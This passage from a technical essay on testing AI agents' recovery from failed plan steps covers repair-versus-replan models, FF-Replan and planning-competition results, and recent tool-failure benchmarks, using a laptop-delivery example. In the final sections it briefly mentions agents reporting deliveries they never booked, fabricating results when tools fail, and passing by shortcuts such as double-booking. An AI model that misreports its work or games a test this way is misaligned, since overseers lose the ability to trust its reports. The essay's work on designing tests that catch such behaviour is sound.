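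The depth of the damage, *d*, is the share of the plan's steps that the fault puts in doubt. For the laptop plan, before any step has been carried out, it works out as follows:

| Step lost | Steps in doubt | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the address | 1, 5, 6 | 3/6 |
| 2. Check stock | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 4/6 |
| 3. Reserve a laptop | 3, 5, 6 | 3/6 |
| 4. Get approval | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4/6 |
| 5. Book the courier | 5, 6 | 2/6 |
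| 6. Notify the employee | 6 | 1/6 |

The middle column contains 17 entries, which gives the earlier average of 17/6, or about 2.8 steps.

Tewari assumes that as the depth of the damage, *d*, increases, repair takes more effort and its result gets worse and further from the old plan, while the effort of replanning stays the same. Repair's advantage therefore shrinks steadily, so there is at most one depth at which repairing and replanning are equally good. The agent should repair below that depth and replan above it. If the threshold were 0.6, the agent should repair the plan after losing the courier and replan after losing the stock check. When replanning is worth less than stopping, the agent should repair shallow damage and stop if the damage is deep. If departures from the old plan are penalized heavily enough, repair beats replanning at every depth.

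Strictly, the model counts only the steps that remain. If the courier refuses after the agent completes steps 1 to 4, both remaining steps are in doubt and the depth is 2/2, the maximum, even though the approval and the reservation are still valid. If a second courier can take over, only one of the two steps is lost. Anyone who uses this measure to set a correct answer has to specify where the count begins and whether substitutes exist.

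Suppose a shop could deliver a laptop two days sooner than the second courier, and the company values those two days at $100. Switching couriers has a distance of 2. Ordering from the shop has a distance of 7, because it removes the courier booking and the original notice and adds five actions: finding a shop, getting the purchase approved, placing the order, releasing the reserved laptop and sending a new notice. If computing costs are equal, the second courier is the better choice when the stability price, which is what each changed action costs other people, is more than $100/(7 − 2), or $20.

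If neither replanning nor changing the plan carries a penalty, Tewari's agent makes a new plan after every disturbance. When replanning itself has no penalty, the only reason to keep the old plan is that others depend on it, which is close to what Cushing and Kambhampati had argued informally. But the model still penalizes disruption by the number of changed actions, and the warehouse and van examples show how misleading that number can be. A tester who knows which commitments matter should penalize breaking them directly.

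The travel results also cast doubt on the assumption that shallow repairs take few tokens. Tewari concedes that a language model may use about the same number of tokens for a repair whatever the damage. If repair uses more tokens than replanning, as direct editing did, replanning can be the better choice even for shallow damage, unless repair offers enough extra stability or quality to justify the difference.

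The right response to a fault may also depend on how often the plan has already been repaired. Tewari supposes that each repair leaves the plan a little harder to adapt, and calls the accumulated burden patch debt, though he notes that some repairs tidy a plan up and would reduce the debt. After enough repairs, an agent may do better to replan in response to a fault that it would have patched the first time. Investigating the damage also takes resources, and is worthwhile only if the answer could change the decision. If every plausible cause of a fault calls for a new plan, an agent is not wrong to replan without investigating.

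In Tewari's model, an agent may stop because success would cost too much, even though a valid route exists. Yuan and colleagues would count that as a failure in their travel study. The two standards would conflict, for example, if an agent stopped because the last available courier charged more than the laptop was worth. A tester can avoid the dispute by putting a price limit in the task, so that any route above the limit is impermissible.

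### What the evaluator has to write down

The evaluator should settle three matters before the first run, because it is easy to adjust the standard afterwards to suit a favourite agent.

Testers must decide whether any valid outcome counts. Yuan and colleagues accept every itinerary that passes their checks, even if it differs from the reference repair. This is a sensible default because an agent may find a solution the tester didn't think of, but it requires a complete set of checks. In the laptop task, the checks should cover the price and any leftover reservation as well as the delivery.

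The evaluator has to decide whether to deduct points for unnecessary changes. If so, the evaluator has to define what counts as a change (an action, a booking or a broken commitment) and tell the agent that stability matters. The penalty should apply only when comparing valid outcomes with each other.

The evaluator also has to decide who must approve a change. The manager approved a replacement laptop, but that may not cover buying one from a shop. Tewari points out that if every revision needs approval, and getting it is equally burdensome each time, the choice between repair and replanning stays the same but stopping becomes more attractive. If only the purchase needs approval, the second courier gains an advantage. A test that requires approval also needs a person or program to act as the manager and give or refuse it. Without a reply, an agent that correctly asks and waits will look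 the same as one that is stuck.

For the laptop task, the written standard might be: "Any delivery by Thursday within the approved price passes. Changing couriers needs no approval, but buying another laptop does. Other changes carry no penalty unless they break an arrangement mentioned in the task. Stopping passes only if no permitted plan can meet the deadline." Another evaluator could reasonably allow a Friday delivery, and an agent that failed under the first standard might then pass for the same actions.

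## Testing what an agent has prepared before anything fails

Some failures leave an agent with no good response. If it has already spent the whole delivery budget on a courier that never turns up, it cannot pay a second one. It could have prevented this earlier, when it chose whom to pay. A tester can examine that choice in a run where no step fails, and can also describe a fault and ask the agent what it would do.

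### Plans with branches

A contingency plan is a response chosen before the fault occurs. Planning researchers often write such responses into the plan, which makes it a conditional plan. Belle (2022) describes a conditional plan as a tree that branches on the agent's sensor readings. In part of the tree for the laptop, the agent might ask the courier whether it serves the district, book it if it does, and book the second courier if it doesn't.

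A complete tree soon becomes too large to build. If each of the six steps in the laptop plan could succeed or fail, a tree with a branch for every combination would have 64 branches. Mausam, Smith and Thiébaux call this approach "very difficult" in *Probabilistic Temporal Planning*. They also list the drawbacks of replanning after each surprise, which include lost opportunities and dead ends (states from which the agent can no longer reach the goal).

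One compromise is to prepare only for the most likely failures. In *Just-In-Case Scheduling*, Drummond, Bresina and Swanson (1994) did this for a telescope, whose schedule can break if an observation takes longer than expected. Their algorithm starts with an ordinary schedule, finds the point where it is most likely to break, and has the scheduler produce an alternative for that case. It then repeats the process to cover further breaks. They report that the algorithm performed extremely well on a representative telescope problem.

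In the laptop task, an agent should consider whether it could recover from a problem as well as how likely the problem is. The most likely problem might be an out-of-date address, which the agent can correct by asking the employee. A courier that fails and keeps the money may be rarer, but no later plan can make up for it. An agent with time to prepare for only one of these should prepare for the courier failure.

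### FF-Replan and the 2004 competition

In 2004 the International Planning Competition added a track for problems in which actions have uncertain results. Most entrants took the probability of each outcome into account when choosing an action. The winner, FF-Replan, used the probabilities only to decide which outcomes to ignore. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007), in *FF-Replan*, describe how it works:

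1. Keep the most likely outcome of each action and delete the others, so that every action appears to have a certain result.
2. Give the simplified problem to FF, a fast ordinary planner, and start carrying out its plan.
3. If an action leads to a state the plan did not predict, make a new plan from that state, using the same simplified problem.
4. Continue until the goal holds.

The competition allowed each planner thirty runs per problem, with 15 minutes for all thirty. Yoon and colleagues later tried a second version of FF-Replan on the same problems. It turns every possible outcome into a separate action, so a booking that might fail becomes two actions, a successful booking and an unsuccessful one. The planner can then simply choose the successful one, as if it controlled its own luck. Adding up the published results by type of problem gives:

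| Problems | Runs | Goal reached by the 2004 winner | Goal reached by the later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 about stacking blocks or delivering boxes | 420 | 360 | 420 |
| 3 others without dead ends | 90 | 44 | 89 |
| 3 with dead ends | 90 | 10 | 23 |

In the block and box problems, the usual mishaps are a block falling onto the table or a truck arriving in the wrong city. A planner can recover from either by making a new plan, so success depended on planning quickly. The winner solved twelve of these fourteen problems in all thirty runs. No other planner without human guidance or prior training did so on more than five.

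In one of the dead-end problems, a car drives to a destination and has a 15% chance of a flat tyre on every move. The shortest route has nine moves and no spare tyres along the way, so a car that takes it arrives with probability 0.85⁹, or about 23%. A longer route passes places that stock spares and raises the chance to about 57%. FF-Replan had deleted flat tyres from the problem, so the longer route offered it no advantage. It arrived in 7 of its 30 runs (23%). A rival called mGPT, which used the probabilities, arrived in 16.

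Using the probabilities did not guarantee success either. In another dead-end problem, a block may explode when put down and destroy whatever is underneath. The two versions of FF-Replan succeeded in 3 and 5 of 30 runs, and every other planner failed in all 30.

### When preparation makes a difference

Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, responded by working out which problems a replanner cannot handle as well as a planner that considers the probabilities. According to the summary by treszkai (2018), in *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, such a problem has three features:

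- There is more than one path from the start to the goal.
- The agent's choice of action, and not luck alone, affects which path it takes.
- The agent can reduce its risk of reaching a dead end by choosing one action over another, and both actions leave some chance of reaching the goal.

The third condition excludes problems in which every option is equally risky or the bad option could never have worked. The 2004 block-stacking problem fails this condition because it has no dead ends.

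In their simplest example, someone is stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Calling for help is certain to work. Climbing down without the ladder is quicker but has a 40% chance of a fatal fall. A planner that keeps only the most likely outcome of each action treats climbing down as safe and chooses it because it takes fewer steps. Treating each outcome as a separate action with the same cost leads to the same choice. A third method sets the cost of an outcome at minus the logarithm of its probability. Climbing down safely then has a cost of −ln 0.6, or about 0.51, and calling for help has a cost of 0, so the planner calls for help. This method finds the most likely course of events, which gives the right plan here, but treszkai notes that it gives poor plans for many other problems.

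Yoon and colleagues largely accept the criticism. They attribute FF-Replan's performance to competition problems that mostly did not test the full difficulty of planning under uncertainty. But adding dead ends doesn't necessarily make problems test it. Five of the nine domains in the 2006 competition had dead ends, and when they ran the later version of FF-Replan on those problems, it had the highest success rate in three of the five. On a new set of tyre problems, it succeeded in 82% of runs. They found that many of these problems did not require a careful choice of route, and that the program had apparently succeeded by luck on some of the others.

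They suggest that organisers run a replanner while designing the problems, to check that it does badly. The same check would work for tests of AI agents. A tester can run a simple agent that always takes the shortest route and replans after each failure. If it does as well as an agent that looks ahead, the tasks do not reward preparation.

### Paying the courier

Suppose the delivery budget is $40 and two couriers each charge $40. Courier A accepts bookings immediately but fails to collect the parcel 20% of the time. Courier B always delivers, but the agent has to open an account first. The agent can read all of this before it pays, and there is enough time to try both.

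| A's payment | Book A and replan if it fails | Open an account and book B |
|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable | 80% success | 100% success |
| Refundable | 100% success | 100% success |

FF-Replan would book A in either case, because A will most likely collect the parcel and booking it takes one step instead of two. If the payment is non-refundable and A fails, the budget is gone and the agent has reached a dead end, even if it knows about B.

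If A refunds the payment, booking A first is more efficient. It takes one step, plus two more in the 20% of cases where A fails, for an average of 1.4 steps, while going straight to B always takes two. The tester should use both versions of the task, because an agent that always chooses the reliable courier would pass the non-refundable version without considering the refund. An agent that understands the difference should try A only when the payment is refundable.

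A tester who checks only whether the laptop arrives will often miss a bad choice. An agent that makes the non-refundable payment to A still succeeds in 80% of runs, and has about a one in three chance (0.8⁵) of succeeding five times in a row. Scoring the choice of courier reveals the mistake in a single run, even if the laptop arrives. An average score can also hide the difference. If one task in ten has a non-refundable payment like this and the rest have no dead ends, an agent that never looks ahead would score 98% and a careful one 100%.

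In a more realistic version, B might fail 5% of the time, so even the best agent would succeed only 95% of the time. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016) point out in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning* that unavoidable dead ends are common when actions may fail or resources are limited, and both are true here. The tester should calculate the highest achievable success rate and compare the agent's rate with it, so that the agent isn't penalized for bad luck.

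### Asking for the next step

The courier choice tests whether an agent avoids a dead end. To test whether it knows what to do after a fault, a tester can show it the record of a half-finished run and ask for the next step. The question is static because nobody carries out the answer.

The Agent Planning Benchmark, which Sun and colleagues released in June 2026, contains 300 questions of this kind about broken tools. To make each one, they took a recorded run, replaced the result of an important tool with an erroneous one, and added another tool that does the same job under a different name. In the laptop example, the record would end with the courier's refusal, and the list of tools would include a second courier.

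They counted switching to the substitute as the best answer. The table gives the results for eight of the twelve models, in percent. The first column comes from separate questions in which no tool had been broken.

| Model | Ordinary next steps correct | Switched to the substitute | Used another tool for something else | Retried the broken tool | Refused or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.1 | 78.0 | 18.3 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
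| GPT-5 | 77.4 | 76.3 | 17.3 | 5.7 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 76.7 | 14.7 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2 | 74.7 | 12.3 | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.6 | 44.3 | 28.3 | 24.3 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3VL-235B | 60.2 | 77.7 | 16.7 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 59.2 | 74.7 | 19.0 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 57.6 | 42.3 | 46.3 | 6.3 | 5.0 |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. Comparing the first two columns is more useful. Qwen3VL-235B, InternVL3.5-241B and GPT-4o did about equally well on ordinary next steps, but Qwen3VL and InternVL3.5 each switched to the substitute in at least 74% of cases, while GPT-4o did so in only 42%. This fits the idea that handling a fault is a separate skill from choosing an ordinary next step, but doesn't prove it, because the two columns use different questions and scoring rules.

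Sun and colleagues treat switching as best in every case, but some of the answers that lost points may have been reasonable. Retrying is correct if the fault is temporary, and a model that used another tool might have been checking whether the first call had gone through. If a tester wants only one answer to be correct, the record should show why it is correct, for example by including a message from the courier saying that it no longer serves the district.

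The questions also require little searching for another route, because the substitute is already in the list and the model only has to recognise it.

Static questions can also test whether a model will stop. In another part of the benchmark, Sun and colleagues removed a tool that was essential to the task, told the model to use it, and asked for a complete plan. The correct response was to refuse. GPT-5 did so in 75% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 16%. The two had switched to a substitute about equally often, so a test of substitution alone would have missed this difference.

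PlanBench, an earlier benchmark from 2023 that Sun and colleagues compare with their own, includes a replanning test in which an unexpected event changes the situation partway through a plan and the model has to write a new one. Writing a whole plan is more demanding than naming one step, because a model might correctly name the second courier and still be unable to plan the steps after the booking.

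### Whether good answers lead to good runs

Static questions present every model with the same fault at the same point, whereas in a live run an agent may take another route and never encounter it. Testers also don't have to build a working courier service, and a wrong answer doesn't send out a real courier.

But the question leaves out some of the work an agent would normally have to do. The fault is usually in the last result the model reads, where it is easier to notice than in the middle of a long run. The model did not choose the earlier steps, so its answer cannot show whether it would have avoided a dead end. A correct next step also does not show that the model could complete the recovery.

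Sun and colleagues tested whether agents get better results when they carry out better plans. They used 200 tasks from each of two simulated environments, ToolSandbox and τ²-bench. Three models each wrote and carried out a plan for every task. Gemini 3 Pro then criticised each plan without revealing the reference answer, and the model that wrote it revised the plan and carried out the new version. The ToolSandbox score measures, in percent, how closely a run matches a reference, and the τ²-bench score is an average reward.

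| Environment | Model | Correct plans, before → after revision | Live score, before → after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox | GPT-4o | 61.5% → 84.5% | 79.2 → 83.3 |
| ToolSandbox | Qwen3VL-235B | 75.5% → 88.0% | 79.1 → 84.6 |
| ToolSandbox | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.5% → 92.0% | 86.0 → 89.4 |
| τ²-bench | GPT-4o | 35.0% → 65.5% | 0.56 → 0.63 |
| τ²-bench | Qwen3VL-235B | 32.5% → 62.5% | 0.58 → 0.61 |
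| τ²-bench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.0% → 83.5% | 0.62 → 0.69 |

Live scores rose in all six cases, so plan quality matters, but large improvements in the plans produced much smaller improvements in the live runs. On τ²-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly doubled its share of correct plans and gained 0.07 in reward. The static score was also unreliable for ranking models. Before revision, Qwen3VL-235B's share of correct plans on ToolSandbox was 14 points higher than GPT-4o's, but their live scores were almost identical.

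Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, found a similar gap on real websites. They gave agents 104 tasks, such as finding the opening hours of the nearest branch of a shop. When GPT-5 nano, the main model they tested, was given a plan written by people and only had to carry it out, it succeeded in only 36.4% of tasks. It often repeated actions that had already failed, or clicked on things that had no effect. An agent like this could answer a static question perfectly and still fail to recover from a failed step.

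The same study included a replanning test. When an agent repeatedly failed at part of its plan, the model decided whether the plan was salvageable, then either continued from the last successful part or started again. It could do this once per task. The researchers compared the original and revised plans with human plans. After replanning, the share of human steps with an exact counterpart in the agent's plan fell from 60.6% to 56.1% for plain-language plans, and from 67.7% to 59.0% for plans written in a formal planning language. Yet the agents completed substantially more of their subgoals and more of the tasks with the new plans.

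A tester who scored the plans by their resemblance to the human ones would have concluded that replanning made them worse. Part of the drop in scores may come from how the researchers asked for the new plans. They told the model to list only the remaining steps if it kept its old plan, so steps it had already completed could count as missing. Replanning also gave the agent a second attempt, which may explain some of the improvement in live results. A fairer comparison would give another agent the same extra time with its original plan. The faults were whatever happened to go wrong on the websites, including the agent's own mistakes, so the gain does not measure recovery from external faults alone.

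Neither study compares a model's answers about a broken tool with what it does when that tool breaks during a run. A tester could do this by saving a run just after the fault and making two copies, then asking the agent only for its next step in one and letting it carry on in the other. Repeating this across many tasks and several models would show how often a correct answer goes with a successful recovery.

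## Building tasks in which another route exists

In a live test of recovery, the tester has to make sure that the agent can still complete the task by at least one permitted route after a step fails. If the courier refuses and no other delivery is possible, even a perfect agent cannot get the laptop to the employee. Knowing every permitted route also helps, because otherwise the scorer may mark a sensible detour as a mistake.

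It is hard to change a finished task so that one step becomes impossible but another route remains. Disabling a tool at random may remove the only route, or it may make little difference. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) warns that agents may get around a disabled tool with other tools or another strategy, so a person still has to check whether each task is possible. Two benchmarks avoid much of this checking by building alternative routes into their tasks from the start.

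### Splitting one database query into two routes

Wang and colleagues began with Spider, a public dataset that pairs plain-language questions with queries in SQL, the standard database language. One question asks for the employee numbers and salaries of everyone who reports to Shelley. Its query contains a smaller query that finds Shelley's employee number, and the outer query then finds everyone whose manager has that number.

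A program turns this query into functions for the agent:

1. It replaces the manager's name with a blank, so that the query works for any manager.
2. It copies out the inner query as a query of its own.
3. It makes a third query by replacing the inner query with a blank for its result.
4. It wraps each of the three queries in a Python function.

| Function | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 987 | A manager's first name | Employee numbers and salaries of that manager's staff |
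| 985 | An employee's first name | That person's employee number |
| 986 | A manager's employee number | Employee numbers and salaries of that manager's staff |

The agent can call function 987, or it can call 985 and pass the result to 986. Both routes give the same answer because they come from the same query. They share no functions, so blocking any one of the three functions leaves a complete route.

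Only queries with an inner query can be split like this, so Wang and colleagues discarded the rest. They also dropped questions that returned nothing or more than 100 results, which left 413. To get more, they replaced names such as Shelley with others from the same database column and reran the query to find the new answer. This produced 922 questions. They used 92 to develop their prompts and 830 for the test.

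The conversion produced 4,450 functions, so almost all of them are irrelevant to any one question. Their names are only numbers, so the agent has to read the documentation. The agent finds functions through a search tool that returns up to nine short descriptions at a time.

The benchmark program then replaces whichever relevant function the agent calls first with a version that always fails and reports that the function is "currently unavailable". This fault is explicit and permanent, and the agent cannot avoid it by happening to choose the other route.

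In one published run, the model Qwen 2.5 calls function 987 for the Shelley question and gets the error. It then finds 986, which requires Shelley's employee number, and searches twice more before it finds 985. The search results also include two other functions that return employee information for a given first name. Either might supply the number, so this question may have more than two routes. Any extra routes don't affect the score, because Wang and colleagues check only the final answer. But they know only that a route exists, not what all the routes are, so they cannot measure how direct an agent's recovery was.

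### How the models of 2024 did

The study appeared in August 2025 and tested models from 2024, so its scores are now mainly of historical interest. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | No fault | First function blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4 | 41.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1 | 35.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 38.9 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3 | 23.3 |

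Every model lost more than a third of its correct answers. In 57% of Gemini's failures and 53% of GPT-4o's, the right function never appeared in the search results. In about another quarter, it appeared but the agent never used it. Errors in combining two functions accounted for 12% of Gemini's failures and 9% of GPT-4o's, and incorrect use of the right function accounted for 6% and 14%. The published breakdown for the other three models is harder to use because its failure counts do not match their accuracies. The percentages include questions that the agent would have got wrong even without a fault, so they do not isolate the causes of failed recovery.

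A second experiment gives better evidence that search was the main difficulty. Wang and colleagues removed the search tool and put the functions directly in the prompt. When the prompt contained only the three relevant functions, blocking one of them reduced Qwen 2.5's accuracy only a little. Performance fell as they added irrelevant functions. Gemini failed 211 questions with three functions in the prompt and 510 with 81 functions. The number of failures in which it never tried the right function rose from about 69 to 280.

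A drop from 71% to 41% would be less worrying if the second route were harder than the first. Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing questions where the remaining route needed a single call with questions where it needed several. Gemini answered 38.3% of the single-call questions and 43.2% of the multi-call questions. GPT-4o answered 39.9% and 37.3%. Llama 3.3 did much better on the multi-call questions, going from 30.0% to 49.5%. The researchers conclude that longer backup routes are not substantially harder.

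This only partly answers the question. The agent's first call determines which group a question falls into, so the two groups contain different questions. An agent also tends to start with whatever its search turned up first, which could leave it with the route that is harder to find, even if that route is short. A tester can check this by removing the function before the run begins and measuring how often the agent succeeds with the other route alone.

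Some questions were also vague. For example, a question about an election might not specify whether it was national or regional. When Wang and colleagues added clarifying details, Qwen 2.5's score rose to 71.1% without a fault and 47.7% with one, so the model still lost a third of its correct answers. Different models tended to fail on different questions, so a large set of defective questions is unlikely to explain the drop.

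### Drawing the graph before writing the request

Zhu and colleagues built the ToolMaze benchmark, released in June 2026, by creating the solution first and writing the request last, the reverse of the usual order. The benchmark has 270 simulated tools modelled on real services, such as weather reports, currency conversion and flight booking. The tools include 126 groups of alternatives, in which one tool or sequence of tools can do the job of another.

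Each task takes three steps to build:

1. A language model connects tools into a graph, with arrows showing which call uses the output of which. A program checks the structure, and a second model checks that the connections make sense. It would reject a graph that fed a weather report into a share-price look-up.
2. A program works through the groups of alternatives and lists every valid route, leaving out those with redundant calls. The shortest one becomes the default.
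3. A language model writes a request that calls for all the steps without naming the tools. Another model, which sees only the request, tries to reconstruct the graph. Zhu and colleagues keep the task only if the reconstruction matches the original.

The instructions for the first step include rules for what counts as an alternative. All the paths in a group must achieve the same goal, and none may repeat work that an earlier step has done. The next step may use only output that every path supplies. In the laptop task, a plan that ends by sending the employee a tracking number would break this rule if only one of the two couriers issued tracking numbers.

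ToolMaze has 100 tasks for each of four graph types:

| Graph type | Structure | Average number of calls | Valid routes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain | No alternatives | 5.3 | 1 |
| Substitute | Another tool, or a few tools together, can replace one step | 5.75 | 2 |
| Alternative sequence | A different sequence of tools can replace a whole sequence | 6.66 | 2 |
| Several branches | Two or more branch points of these kinds | 11.0 | 6 on average |

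Adding a second courier would make the laptop plan a substitute graph. Delivery to the regional office is closer to an alternative sequence, because it needs both a different address and a different booking.

Every task runs once without a fault and once with each of four faults, so 400 tasks become 2,000 cases. The explicit faults return errors, such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable" for a transient fault and "Tool Permanently Removed" for a permanent one. The silent faults return corrupted data, such as a negative price or a completed order with no order number.

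ToolMaze attaches the fault to a whole group of alternative tools. The first tool the agent calls from the group fails, and the others then work normally. If the tester instead always broke the first courier's booking tool, an agent that tried the second courier first would never encounter the fault, and its success would look like recovery. In graphs with several branches, each branch point can produce one fault, so an agent may have to recover more than once in a run.

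A single chain has no other route, so the correct response to a permanent fault there is to stop and report it. This applies to 200 of the 1,600 cases with a fault. An overall ToolMaze score therefore combines how well an agent finds another route with how well it recognises that there isn't one.

### Results by fault and by graph

The table shows how often five of the nine models succeeded, in percent, when their instructions did not warn them that tools might fail.

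| Model | No fault | Explicit transient | Explicit permanent | Silent transient | Silent permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77 | 49 | 27 | 5.75 | 6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.75 | 60 | 32.5 | 8 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.25 | 59.75 | 30 | 6.75 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.75 | 68 | 34.75 | 12 | 9.75 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5 | 36.5 | 22.75 | 9.5 | 7.25 |

All nine models date from June 2026 or earlier, so current models may do considerably better, but the order of the models is still informative. Claude scored highest without faults but second lowest of these five with either kind of explicit fault. When a retry was enough, DeepSeek lost less than two points, while Claude lost 28. A tester who chose between the two on fault-free runs alone would have picked Claude, which coped worse with errors.

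All five models failed almost completely on silent faults. Retrying fixes a silent transient fault just as it fixes an explicit one, so the difference between those two columns suggests that the agents seldom noticed anything was wrong.

The explicit permanent fault is the clearest test of whether an agent can find another route, because the agent knows that the tool has failed and retrying cannot help. The next table splits the results for this fault by graph type, and its first column of results shows the success rate without a fault.

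| Model | Single chain | Substitute | Alternative sequence | Several branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87 → 6 | 81 → 55 | 79 → 23 | 61 → 24 |
| GLM-5.1 | 87 → 3 | 77 → 67 | 79 → 28 | 60 → 32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 82 → 5 | 74 → 68 | 74 → 38 | 49 → 28 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 68 → 6 | 69 → 51 | 57 → 23 | 32 → 11 |

The single-chain column measures stopping, and the models were very bad at it. Excluding that column raises Claude's success rate with this fault from 27% to 34%, compared with 74% on the same tasks without a fault.

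The two middle columns are the most useful for someone designing a test. Three of the four models did about equally well on both types of task without a fault. With the fault, GLM-5.1 succeeded in 67% of the substitute tasks but only 28% of the tasks with an alternative sequence. The number of routes cannot explain this gap, because both types have two routes per task. A likelier reason is that swapping in one tool is easier than giving up a sequence of calls and starting a different one, although the alternative sequences are also slightly longer. A benchmark that offers only one-for-one substitutes will probably make agents look better at recovery than they are.

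Zhu and colleagues describe their list of routes as provably complete. This holds for the graph if the groups of alternatives are also complete. If two tools could replace each other but were not grouped together, the list would miss a valid route. A missing route matters more in ToolMaze than in the database benchmark, because ToolMaze's scoring examples check whether the agent completed a listed path and made certain required calls.

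In one of those examples, a halt counts as a success on a smart-home task, although in another an agent completes the same task by an alternative path after an explicit permanent fault. Either the silent fault in the first example hit a step with no substitute, or the scorer accepted an unjustified stop. Testers should read a sample of successful runs as well as failed ones to catch stops wrongly scored as successes.

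### Other ways to keep a task solvable

Two other benchmarks from 2026 add spare tools to a large or existing set. When the agent searches for a tool, *PlanBench-XL* (2026) may return a broken version that gives an error or a wrong value, but every task keeps at least one working sequence of calls.

Chen and colleagues added five tools to the 16 in an existing test of online customer service. For example, one new tool finds a product by its name, while the original tool needs a product number. For tasks that require a switch, they chose one of the equivalent tools at random and blocked it throughout the run. Unlike the rule in ToolMaze, this allows an agent to choose the working tool first and never encounter the block.

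Adding the extra routes raised task completion under faults from 20.1% to 31.9% for the smaller of two Qwen3 models, and from 33.3% to 39.4% for the larger. Other calls also failed at random in both conditions, so the gain does not come only from getting around the blocked tool. All five added tools are look-ups, as are all the functions in the database benchmark. An agent can try a second look-up without cancelling anything, but to try a second courier it would have to cancel the first booking.

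*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the situation around the agent. For example, a hotel booking expires or a reserved vehicle moves to another depot. The benchmark has 197 solvable tasks, each with a written recovery path, and 30 impossible ones. To check each task, one model wrote a plan that assumed nothing would go wrong, and another carried it out to confirm that the change made the plan fail. Three people then reviewed the tasks.

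The automatic check does not carry out the recovery path, and an example in the paper shows why it should. An agent has to ship insulin to a clinic before 8:00, but the clinic only opens at 8:00. The clinic then shortens its hours. According to the task's database it will close at noon, but the simulated user tells the agent it closes at 10:00. Neither closing time should affect a delivery due before 8:00. Hui and colleagues use this example to explain how they generate tasks, so the human reviewers may have removed or corrected it, but running the recovery path would have exposed these problems sooner.

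The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 42% of the easy solvable tasks, 31% of the medium ones and 24% of the hard ones. Three of the models also had eight attempts at each task, and the best of them succeeded on fewer than half. Some tasks may be very hard, but without a tested solution it is difficult to rule out that some have no workable route.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, November 2026) reports the most recent results. It tested four agents on 30 tasks with real files, databases and access permissions, where recovery could mean retrying, switching tools or revising the plan. Over 2,100 runs with a fault, the agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of cases, so recovery was still unreliable, at least for these agents.

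### A second route for the laptop

The laptop task needs alternatives that replace the courier booking and still supply whatever the notice to the employee requires. Three delivery options would be enough:

| Option | What the agent must do | What the booking returns |
|---|---|---|
| Courier A to the home | Look up the home address and book | Delivery date and tracking number |
| Courier B to the home | Look up the home address and the parcel's weight, then book | Delivery date and tracking number |
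| Van to the regional office | Look up the office address and book | Delivery date and tracking number |

Delivery must still happen by Thursday and within the approved price. The tester should list these as three routes and accept the steps in any workable order, since the original six-step plan can already be done in eight different orders.

The fault should apply to whichever option the agent tries to book first. That option refuses every request with the message "No new bookings until next Monday." Any of the three could plausibly send this reply, and the Thursday deadline makes waiting useless. The message does not suggest trying someone else, unlike the error in the database benchmark, which gave away part of the answer by telling the agent to try a different function.

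The tester then has to prove that the task is still solvable. To do this, the tester saves the state just after the refusal and has a script carry out each remaining route from there. With three possible first choices and two routes left after each, there are six checks. The script starts after the refusal because a route that works at the beginning may no longer work by then. For example, Courier B's deadline for Thursday deliveries may have passed, or the warehouse may have released the reserved laptop.

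An agent can also pass by a shortcut, such as habitually booking two couriers at once. If one refuses, the other booking goes through, and the agent appears to have recovered without changing its plan. In a nominal run, where neither courier refuses, the same habit leaves two active bookings, so the tester should require exactly one there too.

An agent might also respond to every error by sending the same details to the next booking tool. A script that does only this should fail the task, and here it does, because courier B needs the parcel's weight and the van needs a different address. The tester should include some runs with a transient fault, so that an agent that always switches at the first error loses marks for efficiency.

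The final check should examine the courier's simulated records, because an agent can report a delivery it never booked. It should also compare the date in the employee's notice with the date of the new booking. If an agent finds a route that is not on the list, such as having a colleague collect from the warehouse, the tester should judge it by the written standard and add it to the list if it passes.

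Finally, the tester should make a version without courier B. In that version, an agent that starts with courier A has to change both the address and the booking, and tell the employee to collect the laptop from the office. The results of the two versions should go in separate columns because of the gap between substitutes and alternative sequences in ToolMaze.

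## Building tasks in which no permitted route remains

An agent that tries every delivery option until one works would complete a solvable laptop task. When no option can work, the same habit leads it to keep trying indefinitely or to pay more than the manager approved. A test with only solvable tasks would miss this failure and make an agent that never gives up look ideal, while one with only impossible tasks would do the same for an agent that gives up immediately. A recovery test therefore needs both kinds of task, and the wording of a task should not reveal which kind it is.

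### Three kinds of impossibility

A task is physically impossible if no sequence of actions reaches the goal. It is impossible within the agent's permissions if the only routes to the goal are ones the agent isn't allowed to take. It is impossible under the user's stated requirements if nothing satisfies all of them but a slightly different request would succeed, as with the unavailable hotel in the travel study.

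| Kind | Laptop example | Who could make the task possible |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Nobody can get any laptop to the employee by Thursday | No one |
| Permissions | One courier can deliver by Thursday but charges more than the manager approved | The manager, by raising the limit |
| Requirements | The employee wants a model that the manufacturer has discontinued | The employee, by accepting another model |

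If the tester has a complete list of actions, a search program can show whether a task is physically impossible or blocked only by its rules or requirements. The program first looks for a route that obeys every rule and meets every requirement, and should find none. The tester then lifts the rules, the requirements, or both, and runs the search again. If the program still finds no route with both lifted, the task is physically impossible.

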